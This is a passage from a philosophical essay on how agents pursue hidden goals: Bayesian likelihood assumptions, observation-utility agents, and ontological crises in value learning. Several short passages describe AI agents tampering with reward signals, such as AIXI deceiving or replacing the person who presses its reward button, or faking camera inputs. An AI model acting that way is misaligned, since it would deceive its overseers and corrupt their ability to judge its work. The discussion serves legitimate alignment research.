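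Designers often obtain a likelihood by assuming that people are roughly rational. On the usual version of this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, a person is more likely to choose an option the better it is by their own lights, and a number β sets how strongly. Suppose the user has to pick a rock or a diamond, and whichever one they want is better for them by one unit. They pick the one they want with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β). An agent that starts at 0.5 and sees the user pick a diamond should then have the following credence that the user wants diamonds:

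| Assumed β | Credence that the user wants diamonds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

The observation is the same in each row, and only the assumption about the user differs. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses a parameter of this kind to infer a true reward function from several rough ones that a designer wrote for different environments, and describes it as controlling "how optimal we assume the reward designer to be". In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is a random variable that the agent does not know, and the agent can use a substitute inferred from the designer's choices between pairs of trajectories. That inference also relies on a model of how the designer chooses.

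The agent cannot estimate β by watching the user for longer. Suppose the user picks diamonds 90% of the time. This fits a user who wants diamonds and has a β of about 2.2 exactly as well as it fits a user who wants rocks and has a β of about −2.2, someone who reliably picks the thing they don't want. The two descriptions assign the same probability to any given sequence of choices, so by the proof above, the odds between them never change.

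A defender can fairly say that nobody takes the second description seriously. We know a good deal about people, including that they seldom work against their own aims, and a designer can build that knowledge in. The words "within the model" allow for this. But we gained this knowledge mostly from cases where we thought we already knew what people wanted, such as more money or less pain. Applying it where we don't know what someone wants is reasoning by analogy, and the designer, not the agent, has to decide how far the analogy holds.

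Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a badly specified likelihood may judge a correct update to be uninformative and ignore it. They also note that the rationality assumption does not cover data the agent itself has corrupted, because such data need not look like the choices of a rational user.

They describe an alternative that avoids the problem. The agent works out what reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. In the grid, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there, after which the installed function would reward diamonds. The agent can learn how users update reward functions by observing them, provided that the process works the same way in the real and the imagined case. A critic will notice that this succeeds because the agent now pursues what the user would have entered, which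 it has data about, instead of what the user intends.

### Adding the likelihood to the state

Someone who favors redescription has an obvious response to an uncertain likelihood. If the sponsor doesn't know how her feelings relate to what matters, she can add that relation to the state, like any other unknown fact about the world.

Suppose she sometimes feels a pang when she imagines the plaque leaving without the names. Her pangs may be a good guide, in which case she feels one 80% of the times she imagines this if θ1 is correct and 20% if θ2 is. Or her upbringing may have taught her to worry about trifles and not about what matters, in which case the two percentages are reversed. She thinks θ1 and θ2 are equally likely, is 90% sure that her pangs are a good guide, and treats the two questions as independent. Each cell of the table gives her prior for that combination, followed by the probability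 of a pang given that combination.

| | Pangs are a good guide | Pangs are a bad guide |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 correct | prior 0.45, pang 0.8 | prior 0.05, pang 0.2 |
| θ2 correct | prior 0.45, pang 0.2 | prior 0.05, pang 0.8 |

One pang raises her credence in θ1 from 0.5 to 0.74. Suppose she keeps imagining the plaque every evening for a year and has a pang on about 80% of the evenings. This practically eliminates the two cells in which pangs have a probability of 0.2. The remaining two are "θ1 correct, good guide" and "θ2 correct, bad guide". Both give a pang the same probability, so their odds stay at 0.45 to 0.05. Her credence in θ1 therefore settles at 0.9, and she hires H.

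A friend with the same commission also starts at 0.5 in θ1 but is only 40% sure that such pangs are a good guide. Her priors for the two surviving cells are 0.2 and 0.3. After the same year of pangs, her credence in θ1 is 0.4, and she hires S. The two women started with the same credence in θ1, had the same evidence and followed Bayes' rule, but ended up disagreeing about θ1.

They could try to settle whether pangs are a good guide, for example by asking whether people brought up as they were tend to worry about the right things. To answer that, they need a view about which things are the right ones, or about how far to trust whoever claims to know. The answer to either question can be added to the state as another hidden variable, and a prior over the larger state then determines the result. The sponsor can still calculate, because she can stop this regress at any level and write down a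 joint prior over everything she has listed. But adding a variable never supplies the missing number, because it only replaces one prior with a prior over more combinations.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz 2016) studies a similar situation in economics, without reference to values. Two people watch the same endless series of signals about a state that neither can observe. If both know exactly how the signals depend on the state, they end up agreeing, whatever their priors. The paper then makes each person slightly unsure of this dependence. In its leading example, each is almost certain that the signals' accuracy is very close to some estimate, but the two estimates differ a little, and each person leaves a small probability that the signals mean nothing. Each now expects to learn the state and expects the other to fail. This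 is because the frequency of signals that one person finds informative lies just outside the narrow range that the other finds informative, so the other will decide that the signals mean nothing and go back to the prior. If the priors are 1/3 and 2/3, the final credences stay at least about 1/3 apart, even as the doubt about the signals shrinks towards zero.

The two people eventually agree about how often each signal will occur, but they can't agree about the state, and Acemoglu and colleagues observe that in most economic situations the state is what people care about. The result depends on the exact form of the doubt. In one standard family of cases, disagreement persists if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly but disappears if it falls off fast. Still, the example shows that the sponsors' trouble does not come from anything peculiar to values, since uncertainty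 about a likelihood is enough to produce it.

### Whether ordinary induction is any better off

Defenders of redescription can use this last point. If unresolvable disagreement also arises over ordinary facts, the critic has blamed hidden goals for a feature of all inductive reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for any body of evidence, it is easy to construct hypotheses that fit it perfectly. Only low priors can rule these out, because likelihoods cannot. In game theory, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that an account of learning needs "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs". Nobody concludes from such results that physicists should stop assigning probabilities, so defenders can argue that the sponsor should not be held to a higher standard.

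The critic can answer that in physics a poor prior gets corrected. Suppose someone thinks it 100 times more plausible that a coin is fair than that it lands heads three times in four, and 72 of the next 100 tosses are heads. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, the fair coin is then less than a hundredth as plausible as the biased one. This person's predictions failed, and the failure overturned a strong prior. The sponsor who starts at 0.7 when she should have started at 0.5 makes no prediction that could fail because of that error.

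The contrast is real but needs two qualifications. First, failed predictions can correct a prior only if it leaves room for correction. Someone who gives the truth a probability of zero will never come to believe it, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people in the standard model keep trusting it even when they see frequencies that are practically impossible under it. Second, the contrast does not match the distinction between facts and values, because some disagreements about physical facts cannot be corrected. Once the spacecraft has gone, two people may have different credences about whether the names are on the plaque, and if nobody kept records, nothing will correct either of them.

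What does distinguish the hidden goal is the cost of being wrong. Take two observationally equivalent hypotheses about a ball, one on which it is an ordinary ball and one on which it ceases to exist whenever nobody is looking. A juggler who cares only about what she will see and feel can have any odds she likes between them. The expected utility of an act a under hypothesis k is

EU(a | k) = Σ P(h | a, k) · u(h), summed over histories h

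and P(h | a, k) is the same for both hypotheses, so each act is worth the same under both. Her prior can't be corrected, but it also can't lead her to a worse choice. The mother who wants her son abroad to be happy is in a different position. "He is happy" and "he is unhappy and hides it perfectly" may give every telephone call the same probability, yet whether she should fly out to see him can depend on the odds between them. The same is true of the two sponsors, who hire different contractors because of a difference that nothing they observe will remove.

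The defender is right that everyone relies on priors they cannot check against evidence, and the critic is right that this matters more for people with hidden goals. The mother can still form her prior from cases like her son's, because she has known other sons, some of whom hid their unhappiness until it came out. Doctors do the same when they start from the rate of infection in a patient's risk group. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, a patient who tests positive for HIV has a 69% chance of being infected if the group's rate is 10%, but only a 2% chance if the rate is 0.1%. The prior makes a very large difference here, but it is based on a count of actual patients.

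It's hard to see what the sponsor could count to estimate p. Cases like the aunt's wishes or the diner's palate are no guide, because she is unsure whether any such fact settles her own case. She can still argue about p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends priors in science because people support them with plausibility arguments, and she might argue that a ceremony in honour of nothing would be absurd. Such arguments may persuade her, and they may be good. In science, though, people can check how reliable a style of argument has been on questions that experiments later decided, and nobody has a comparable record for arguments about what ultimately matters.

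Moving the difficulty can still make it smaller. *Fully updated deference* suggests that a rule for arriving at the right values from evidence might be far simpler to write down than the values themselves, although it reports that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed. Such a rule can simplify the task only to the extent that evidence bears on the hypotheses. When two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the designer's prior has to contain the whole answer.

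## The view that utility should be defined on observations

An agent can avoid relying on a prior that nobody can check if its goal depends only on what it observes. On this view, the sponsor's utility should be a function of her history. It might depend on whether there is a ceremony, as it does under θ2, or on whether a photograph arrives. She could then always tell how well she had done.

### From rewards to histories

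Researchers developed this view for artificial agents, starting from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Each observation that AIXI receives comes with a number called a reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In the notation used for the value learner, the value of an action a is

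V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · (the rewards in h′ from now on)

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaces the rewards with a utility function U that scores the complete history:

V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · U(h′)

An agent that follows the second formula is an observation-utility agent. Dewey's value learner uses the same formula but replaces U with an average of utility hypotheses, weighted by its credence in each.

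The two formulas differ in where the score comes from. A reward reaches the agent from outside, like any other observation. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, imagines that AIXI gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A sufficiently clever AIXI would realise that it can threaten or deceive Bob, or have him replaced by someone more obliging. U, by contrast, is part of the agent from the start. Heinisch points out that rewards are a special case, since U could add up the rewards in the history. Other choices of U require the designer to describe good histories in advance, while Bob only has to recognise good results. Heinisch considers defining such a U strictly harder than using rewards and, for the same reasons, strictly safer.

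In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski explains why an observation-utility agent is safer than an agent that tries to predict its scoring system's output. The predicting agent has an incentive to manipulate the scoring system. An observation-utility agent applies its current utility function to every plan, including plans to change that function. It therefore gains nothing from a change that produces higher scores later unless the resulting history is good by its current function.

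A reader of Heinisch's essay gives a numerical example. An agent sends one message now and another later, and a program will predictably replace the agent's utility function between the two.

| Messages sent | Utility by the current function | Utility by the later function |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Whichever message the agent sends first, it will send B second, because by then it will be using the later function. An agent that wants the highest score at the end will start with A and score 10. An agent that judges by its current function will start with B, because by that function starting with A leads to −1 and starting with B leads to 1. It would have preferred to send A twice, but it can't rely on its later self to send A.

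If an agent judges outcomes by its current utility function U, this protects U from tampering but not the inputs to U. If U scores what a camera shows, the agent may still gain by holding a picture in front of the camera, which is a form of input tampering.

### Dewey's generality result

Dewey also proves that any agent can be written as an observation-utility agent. Let A be a rule that fixes an agent's action after every possible history. Define U as 1 if every action in the history is the one A prescribes at that point, and as 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises expected U gets 1 if it always follows A and 0 otherwise, so it always follows A.

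The result means that the sponsor who cares about the plaque also has a utility function over histories. This isn't strong support for the observation view, because the proof works for every rule, however pointless. A sponsor who always hires the first contractor in the directory gets a utility function that assigns 1 to the histories in which she does so. Since the result excludes no behaviour, observing how someone behaves can't confirm it.

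The constructed function also leaves out the agent's reasons. Suppose the sponsor hires H for the sake of the names and would switch to S if she learned that S had become more reliable. Her function assigns 1 to histories in which she follows this rule. The plaque doesn't appear in the function, and anyone who followed the same rule out of habit would have the same one. A designer can't use the construction to find a good goal either, since writing down U requires knowing what A would do in every situation.

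*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* contains a similar construction and describes the resulting pairs of agents as "behaviorally identical but mechanistically distinct". The essay classifies agents by whether their utility functions apply to states of the environment, observations, the agent's internal states, or actions. An agent that wants there to be many paperclips has a utility function over states of the environment, while an agent that cares only about twitching has one over actions. Dewey's constructed function is closer to the twitching agent's than to that of someone who hopes to see a ceremony, because it scores actions and uses observations only to look up which action was due.

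So the generality result shows that utilities over histories can represent any pattern of choice, but not that anyone's goal is about her history.

### Two worlds with the same history

The main objection to the observation view is that two worlds can give the agent the same history and still differ in ways the agent cares about. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines utility on sequences of perceptions and acknowledges that this may be its most philosophically questionable assumption. It compares the assumption to supposing that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends rather than about the people themselves.

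Suppose the sponsor is certain of θ1, hires S and never hears about the plaque again. Her history is the same whether the names are there or missing, so a function of her history must assign both worlds the same number, although θ1 assigns them 10 and 0.

A defender of the observation view can reply that the sponsor chooses between actions, not worlds, and each action leads to one of those two worlds with some probability. A utility over histories could therefore assign the wrong number to each world and still lead her to the right choices, if the averages are right. Such a function exists for any hidden goal and any fixed prior.

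### Translating a hidden goal

Let Z be the latent variable, such as the condition of the plaque, and let u(Z) be the utility of each of its values. A policy, written π, is a rule for what to do after each possible history so far. The agent has a joint credence P(h, z | π) that the complete history will be h and the latent variable will have the value z if she follows π. Define a new function on histories:

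v(h) = E[u(Z) | h] = Σ P(z | h) · u(z), summed over the values z

This is the utility that the agent would expect from Z if she knew the complete history and nothing else. The expected value of u under a policy is then

E[u(Z) | π] = Σ P(h, z | π) · u(z), summed over all pairs (h, z)

= Σ P(h | π) · [Σ P(z | h, π) · u(z)]

= Σ P(h | π) · v(h)

The second line groups the pairs by history, using the law of total expectation, by which an average equals the average of the averages within each group. The third line substitutes v(h) for the bracket. Every policy therefore has the same expected value under v as under u, so the two functions rank all policies the same way.

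The proof relies on three assumptions. The expected utility must exist, which it does whenever u is bounded. The agent must use the same prior to calculate v and to predict histories. Finally, P(z | h, π) must equal P(z | h), meaning that once the history is known, the policy gives no further information about Z.

The last assumption fails if something in the world responds to the agent's policy and not just to her actions. Suppose a contractor can judge from a client's character whether she would sue if no photograph came. He sends every client a photograph, but etches the names only for the ones who would have sued. A sponsor who would have sued and a sponsor who wouldn't have sued then have the same history, since the photograph arrives and nobody sues, but only the first gets her names etched. No function of the history can give these two policies different values.

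In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call a model "dualistic" if its agent affects the environment only through set channels, as AIXI does. They argue that real agents are part of their environments and have no such well-defined channels. The environment may even contain copies of the agent. The translation is therefore safest for the idealised agents that the observation view started from.

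The sponsor's case meets all three assumptions if the contractors respond only to what she does. Suppose again that she is certain of θ1, and that S may send her a photograph. As before, the photograph arrives with probability 0.8 if the names are there and 0.2 if they are not. Since S etches the names half the time, a photograph arrives with probability 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. If it arrives, her credence in the names is 0.8, so v = 0.8 · 10 = 8. If it does not, her credence is 0.2 and v = 2. The expected value of hiring S is

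0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 2 = 5

which is what θ1 gives directly, as 0.5 · 10. If H never sends photographs, the history in which she hires H has v = 9, so she hires H on either calculation.

### The prior inside the utility function

The observation utility v incorporates part of the agent's prior as well as her goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) keeps the two separate by assigning a probability to each program that might describe the environment and a utility to each history.

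Suppose the sponsor's brother is also certain of θ1 but thinks that S etches the names with probability 0.7. He agrees with her about H and about how photographs depend on the names. Their observation utilities are as follows.

| History | Sponsor's v | Brother's v |
|---|---|---|
| Hire H | 9 | 9 |
| Hire S, photograph arrives | 8 | 9.03 |
| Hire S, no photograph | 2 | 3.68 |

The brother expects a photograph with probability 0.62, so hiring S is worth 0.62 · 9.03 + 0.38 · 3.68 = 7 to him. The siblings have the same goal, but no change of scale would turn one column into the other, because the sponsor's function ranks hiring H above hiring S with a photograph, and the brother's function ranks them in the opposite order.

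Borrowing a utility function from someone with a different prior can lead to bad choices. Suppose the brother must choose between S and a contractor who etches the names with probability 0.65 and sends no photographs. By his own credences, S is worth 7 and the other contractor 6.5, so he should hire S. If he used his sister's v with his own credences, S would be worth 0.62 · 8 + 0.38 · 2 = 5.72, and he would hire the other contractor. Borrowing her u would not cause this problem.

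A similar problem arises when someone thinks of a possibility that her prior left out. Suppose the sponsor had never considered that S might fake a photograph, but now does, and concludes that S is just as likely to send one when the names are missing as when they are present. If her utility is θ1, she changes the likelihood, and a photograph leaves her expected utility at 5. If her utility is the old v, a photograph is still worth 8 to her, and she would want one even if she knew it was uninformative. She could redefine v as ten times her final credence in the names, but then becoming more gullible would increase her utility.

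The translation also covers only the agent's own choices. Suppose that after the ceremony a friend discovers the names are missing. He can have them added before the launch, and the sponsor will never find out. Her history will be the same whatever he does, so her v gives him no reason to act. But under θ1, adding the names raises her utility from 0 to 10. To act on her behalf, the friend needs to combine her utility for the plaque with his own information about it, and he can't recover that utility from a single number like v = 5. Many people want their friends to act for them in this way. The dying man did, since his history would end before anyone kept or broke the promise.

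### What the agent has to know

A theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also illustrates the difference between goals about hidden states and goals about observations. It concerns how much an agent must know about its environment to achieve a wide range of goals. The agent moves between states that it may not be able to observe, and the goals are about those states.

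Suppose an action taken in state s leads to state s′ with probability q. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it achieves if it starts with action a and at most k of the next 20 tries lead to s′, or if it starts with action b and more than k of them do. An agent that acts optimally will start with the action that gives it the better chance. If q is 0.35, it will choose b for every k up to 6 and a from 7 onwards, since the chance of at most 6 successes is 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60. The experimenter can infer from the switch that q is about a third. Cifuentes proves that estimates of this kind become accurate as the number of tries grows, provided the agent always achieves more than half of the best possible chance of success.

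The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so, as the sponsor can. Cifuentes contrasts this with goals about observations, for which an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For instance, if every state looks the same, no action changes what the agent will see.

This is compatible with the translation, which turns any hidden goal into a utility over histories, because the observation goals that Cifuentes has in mind are simple conditions on what the agent sees and does, while v is an average over what it can't see. For the either-or goal with k = 7, if the agent moves at random after its first action, v is 0.60 for histories that begin with a and 0.40 for histories that begin with b. An agent with this v can choose a without knowing anything about q, because whoever calculated these values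 used q. Under the translation, the agent can be ignorant of the hidden states only because its utility function contains the relevant knowledge.

### Histories that stop

Defining utility on histories still requires deciding what utility to give a history that stops. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) face this question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they generalise AIXI to a broad class of utility functions over histories, with or without rewards. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses predict a finite number of observations and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

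One interpretation is that the missing probability is a chance of death, in which case the utility function has to score finite histories as well as infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation, that the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next. For this case, they consider the cautious rule of assuming the worst continuation.

The interpretation of the missing probability can change what the agent should do. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death and there are no rewards after it, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, and the lowest reward the environment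 gives is 1, then even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so action 2 is better.

The authors know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually coincides with a chance of death, and they add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An agent whose utility is defined on observations therefore has to interpret the missing probability, and its observations don't settle how.

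Wyeth and Hutter also require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of the history almost fixes its utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their counterexample, an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better.

Translated hidden goals can violate this condition. Suppose a buyer cares only whether a boat is sound and could consult surveyors of the usual kind forever. If the share of passes settles near 80%, the boat is sound and v is 1. If it settles near 20%, v is 0. After any finite run of reports, the share could still settle near either value, so v is not continuous, and the theorem does not guarantee that an agent with this utility has a best policy. The translation is still valid, and a best policy may exist anyway.

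### Whether the translation helps the observation view

The translation helps a defender of the observation view, because it shows that the sponsor's choices do not require a utility that depends on anything beyond her history. The objection about two worlds with the same history therefore does not show that an observation utility would lead her to choose badly. But the view was attractive because it seemed to avoid credences about things nobody observes, and v requires those credences. The photograph is worth 8 only because it makes the names 80% likely. A function that doesn't require such credences, such as 1 for a photograph and 0 for no photograph, would give the sponsor a different goal, which a forgery would satisfy.

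This supports the critics who say that redescription only moves the difficulty. If the sponsor is again unsure whether θ1 or θ2 is correct, translating her redescribed goal into a utility over histories gives 9p to histories in which she hires H and 6 − p to those in which she hires S. Her credence p is then part of her utility function, and the two sponsors' disagreement about p, which no evidence could settle, becomes a difference in their preferences over histories.

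Treating the sponsors as differing in taste may lose little, since it is unclear what fact either could be wrong about. It describes the brother and sister less well. They disagree about how likely S is to etch the names, and an engineer with a camera could have told them before the launch whether S had etched them. If they differed only in taste, they would have no reason to ask the engineer.

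## The view that the hidden variable must first be located

An engineer with a camera can tell the sponsor and her brother whether the names are on the plaque only if all three agree on what counts as the names being there. Suppose the engineer finds no lettering, only a patch of microscopic pits that encodes the names and can't be read without a decoder. The siblings had thought of the names as either there or missing and hadn't considered this case, so the engineer can't answer their question despite knowing exactly what is on the plaque.

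Critics who start from such cases object both to redescribing the states and to seeking better credences. They argue that a credence in a latent variable Z is useful only in a model in which Z means something, so a goal must be possible to locate as well as evaluate before anyone else can act on it.

### Values about the world in the valuer's own terms

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI assistant that learns what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. If none of the pictures show it, she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If some show mass graves in news reports, she ranks it low, and the assistant may conclude that she wants killings to stay out of the news.

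The assistant could instead list the actions open to it and ask her to rank them. This would work if she were a perfect reasoner with an accurate model of the world and knew where each action fitted into it. Real people can't foresee most effects of an action, and some actions may be as foreign to them as genetic engineering was to the premodern thinker.

Wentworth then argues that the inputs to people's values must be latent variables in their own models. They can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. These variables feel like things in the world, and some of them do correspond to something. For example, even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree gives information about others. But people can also have concepts that probably correspond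 to nothing, such as ghosts or perpetual motion machines.

If the assistant uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but a better model of its own may not contain the variables her utility function takes as inputs. Wentworth adds that it isn't even clear what makes an estimate of a latent variable "accurate", since people usually judge a model's accuracy by how well it predicts what they will observe.

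The ghost example is less decisive than it first appears. The woman who puts a candle in the window for the ghosts might assign a utility of 10 to happy ghosts, 0 to unhappy ghosts and 6 to no ghosts. Ordinary expected utility theory then covers the case, and a friend who is sure there are no ghosts knows that the woman values that state at 6. A problem arises only if the woman has never assigned a value to a world without ghosts.

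Abram Demski has proposed a harder version. In a community where nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, people say they should be honest, work hard and not kill their relatives because the ghosts want them to. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually settle on a new way of living, which a good enough psychologist could predict. But they don't now trust that they would react well, and would want help thinking it through, so a prediction of their reaction does not give the utility function they would endorse.

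### One hidden cause or many linked symptoms

Demski's other example, depression, doesn't depend on anything supernatural. Many psychologists think depression is a set of symptoms, such as poor sleep, low mood and fatigue, that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as a hidden cause of those symptoms.

A model with a hidden variable and a model without one can give every combination of symptoms the same probability. In the first model, half of a clinic's patients are depressed. Poor sleep, low mood and fatigue each have a probability of 0.8 in depressed patients and 0.2 in the others, and within each group the symptoms are independent. The second model has no variable for depression. Poor sleep has a probability of 0.5. Low mood has a probability of 0.68 in patients who sleep poorly and 0.32 in the rest. Fatigue has a probability of 0.76 in patients with both of the other symptoms,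 0.5 in patients with one and 0.24 in patients with neither. The fatigue probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, so the match is exact only before rounding.

Consider a patient with poor sleep and low mood but no fatigue. In the first model, she has a 0.8 chance of being depressed, so someone who knows her symptoms can still be unsure of a further fact, whether she is depressed. In the second model, her symptoms are all there is to know about her.

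An experiment could distinguish these models if the links in the second are causal. Restoring the patient's sleep would then lower the probability of low mood from 0.68 to 0.32, whereas in the first model it would leave her mood unchanged. If the clinic ran the experiment and the results supported the second model, someone who wanted above all to rid the world of depression would have better predictions, but the model would have no variable for depression.

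Demski imagines an artificial assistant that can grasp the detailed model when people can't. The assistant should be better than people at fighting depression, but it has no concept of depression. It shouldn't aim to convince people that they have been cured, and if it uses their cruder model, it wastes what it knows.

One response is that nothing is missing. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables never amount to more than the observed variables and the model's specification. On this view, verbal ability is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. If depression is shorthand in the same way, the assistant should relieve the symptoms and ignore the variable. That is plausible for depression, at least if the symptoms include how the patient feels,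 but much less plausible for the mother whose son is abroad, because she does not regard his happiness as shorthand for a pattern in his telephone calls. Everitt did allow that a scientist may use latent variables to stand for the hypothetical entities of a theory.

### Two maps from the same states

The engineer's findings show what a finer description leaves out. Before the launch, a new contractor, L, who engraves with a laser, tells the sponsor that the plaque could end up in any of four conditions. The sponsor is certain of θ1, on which the names are worth 10. To apply it, she needs a map φ that says, for each fine state f, which value of her own variable it counts as:

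EU = Σ p(f) · u(φ(f)), summed over the fine states

| Fine state | Probability | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names in ordinary letters | 0.4 | there | there |
| The names in coded pits | 0.2 | there | missing |
| Another client's names | 0.3 | missing | missing |
| A blank plaque | 0.1 | missing | missing |

L is worth (0.4 + 0.2) × 10 = 6 on the first map and 0.4 × 10 = 4 on the second. Contractor S, who uses only ordinary letters and succeeds half the time, is worth 5 on either map. So the sponsor should hire L on the first map and S on the second.

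Nobody could choose between the maps by testing predictions, because the probability of an observation e is Σ p(f) · P(e | f), which does not contain φ. Two people could agree on the probability of every photograph, every microscope image and everything that might happen to the plaque, and still disagree about what L is worth. Describing the plaque in more detail doesn't help either, because if the engineer distinguishes twelve kinds of coded pit, the sponsor has to classify twelve states instead of one.

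The four finer states for H and S avoided this problem because they came from splitting "names there" and "names missing", so each was already classified as one or the other. The missing map is a problem only when the finer states come from somewhere else, such as an engineer's model, a new scientific theory or another mind.

A defender of redescription can add the map to the state. If the sponsor has credence r in the first map, L is worth 6r + 4(1 − r) = 4 + 2r, and she should hire L when r is above 0.5. The calculation is correct, but r has the same defect that critics found in p, because no observation of the plaque bears on it. The one thing she can do is ask herself why she wanted the names in space. If she pictured some distant finder reading them, coded pits may not give her what she wanted. This reflection may settle the matter by clarifying what she wants, but it won't tell her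 anything about the plaque.

The demand to locate the variable first is therefore too strong for someone who acts alone with a model that doesn't change. The sponsor chose between H and S by comparing 9p with 6 − p, without locating it. The demand is fair once her model changes or someone else acts for her, and there are four proposals for where the map should come from.

### Matching states by how they behave

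De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the model of states and things it uses to describe its environment. His opening example is an agent with a classical physics model whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc acknowledges that an agent whose utility depends only on its percepts would avoid this crisis, but he rejects that solution because designers care about the environment, not the agent's percepts.

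In de Blanc's proposal, the utility function U applies to the states of the old model, and φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of U under that distribution. To find φ, he pairs it with a map from old states to new ones and chooses the pair that lets each model best simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get close to the new model's prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match after translation. He adds up the remaining discrepancies, using a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and minimises the total.

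He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions that no small change would improve. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one. The new second and fourth positions matched the old second and third, and the new middle position was split almost evenly between those two. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope.

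The same map also gives reasonable results for other goals. If the old positions were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The map loses some detail, though. By de Blanc's figures, the middle of the five new positions is recovered only 28% of the time when translated to the old positions and back, although he says that translating in either direction and back nearly recovers the original position.

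The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see both ends. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels the states, which causes trouble for goals whose fulfillment can never be observed. After the launch, the sponsor's old model of the plaque has two states, which never change and look the same to her. The engineer's model has four, which also never change and look the same. Exchanging "there" and "missing" throughout any pair of maps between these models leaves the total discrepancy unchanged, so the procedure provides no basis for preferring a map on which the blank plaque lacks the names to one on which it has them.

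Including the hiring and the engraving in both models could break the tie, because hiring H makes one of the old states much more probable than the other. But the procedure would still match states by their causes and effects. If coded pits and ordinary letters have the same causes and effects, it cannot distinguish them, even if the sponsor would.

The search always returns the pair of maps with the smallest discrepancy it found, even when nothing in the new model matches. An agent that valued happy ghosts would then pursue whatever behaved most like them. A designer could treat a large remaining discrepancy as a warning, but would have to decide how large is too large. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and calls it ad hoc. It is also impractical for large models.

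### Fixing the interpretation in advance

De Blanc's agent looks for a map after its old model has failed. In a review posted under *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggests building the map into every hypothesis from the start. Kosoy thinks Wentworth's argument neglects the fact that people learn. In Kosoy's view, a person's seemingly fixed and faulty model is better understood as a prior over many models, and the question is how one utility function can apply to all of them.

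Kosoy's answer uses a single, fixed *ontological model*, which has a set of states, a reward r for each state, and transition rules. The rules are deliberately loose, allowing a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation for each state and action. Each hypothesis in the prior is a *refinement* of this model. It has its own states, possibly far more of them, and an interpretation map ι from its states to those of the ontological model. After interpretation, the hypothesis's predictions must be ones the rules allow. The reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

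For the plaque, the ontological model might have two states, "names there" and "names missing", and one rule, that names missing at the launch never appear later. The engineer's four-state model is a refinement of this model under either of the two maps. A hypothesis in which a blank plaque acquires the names in deep space breaks the rule, so it is not a refinement. The agent can therefore learn metallurgy, or replace classical physics with quantum physics, without losing track of its goal.

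Kosoy also considers how to give such a goal to an assistant. The assistant should adopt the user's prior as well as her utility function, because otherwise she might have no reason, from her point of view, to switch it on. This raises the question of how the assistant could do better than the user. Kosoy's answer is that it has different means of acting and observing. These can include access to a programmable computer, so greater intelligence counts as a kind of better equipment.

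The proposal makes the sponsor's problem precise but does not solve it. Her two maps become two hypotheses with the same four states, so her prior over them is again r. Because both hypotheses make the same predictions, evidence does not change their odds. Kosoy lists such ambiguities among the open questions and has studied elsewhere what an agent can learn about rewards it cannot perceive.

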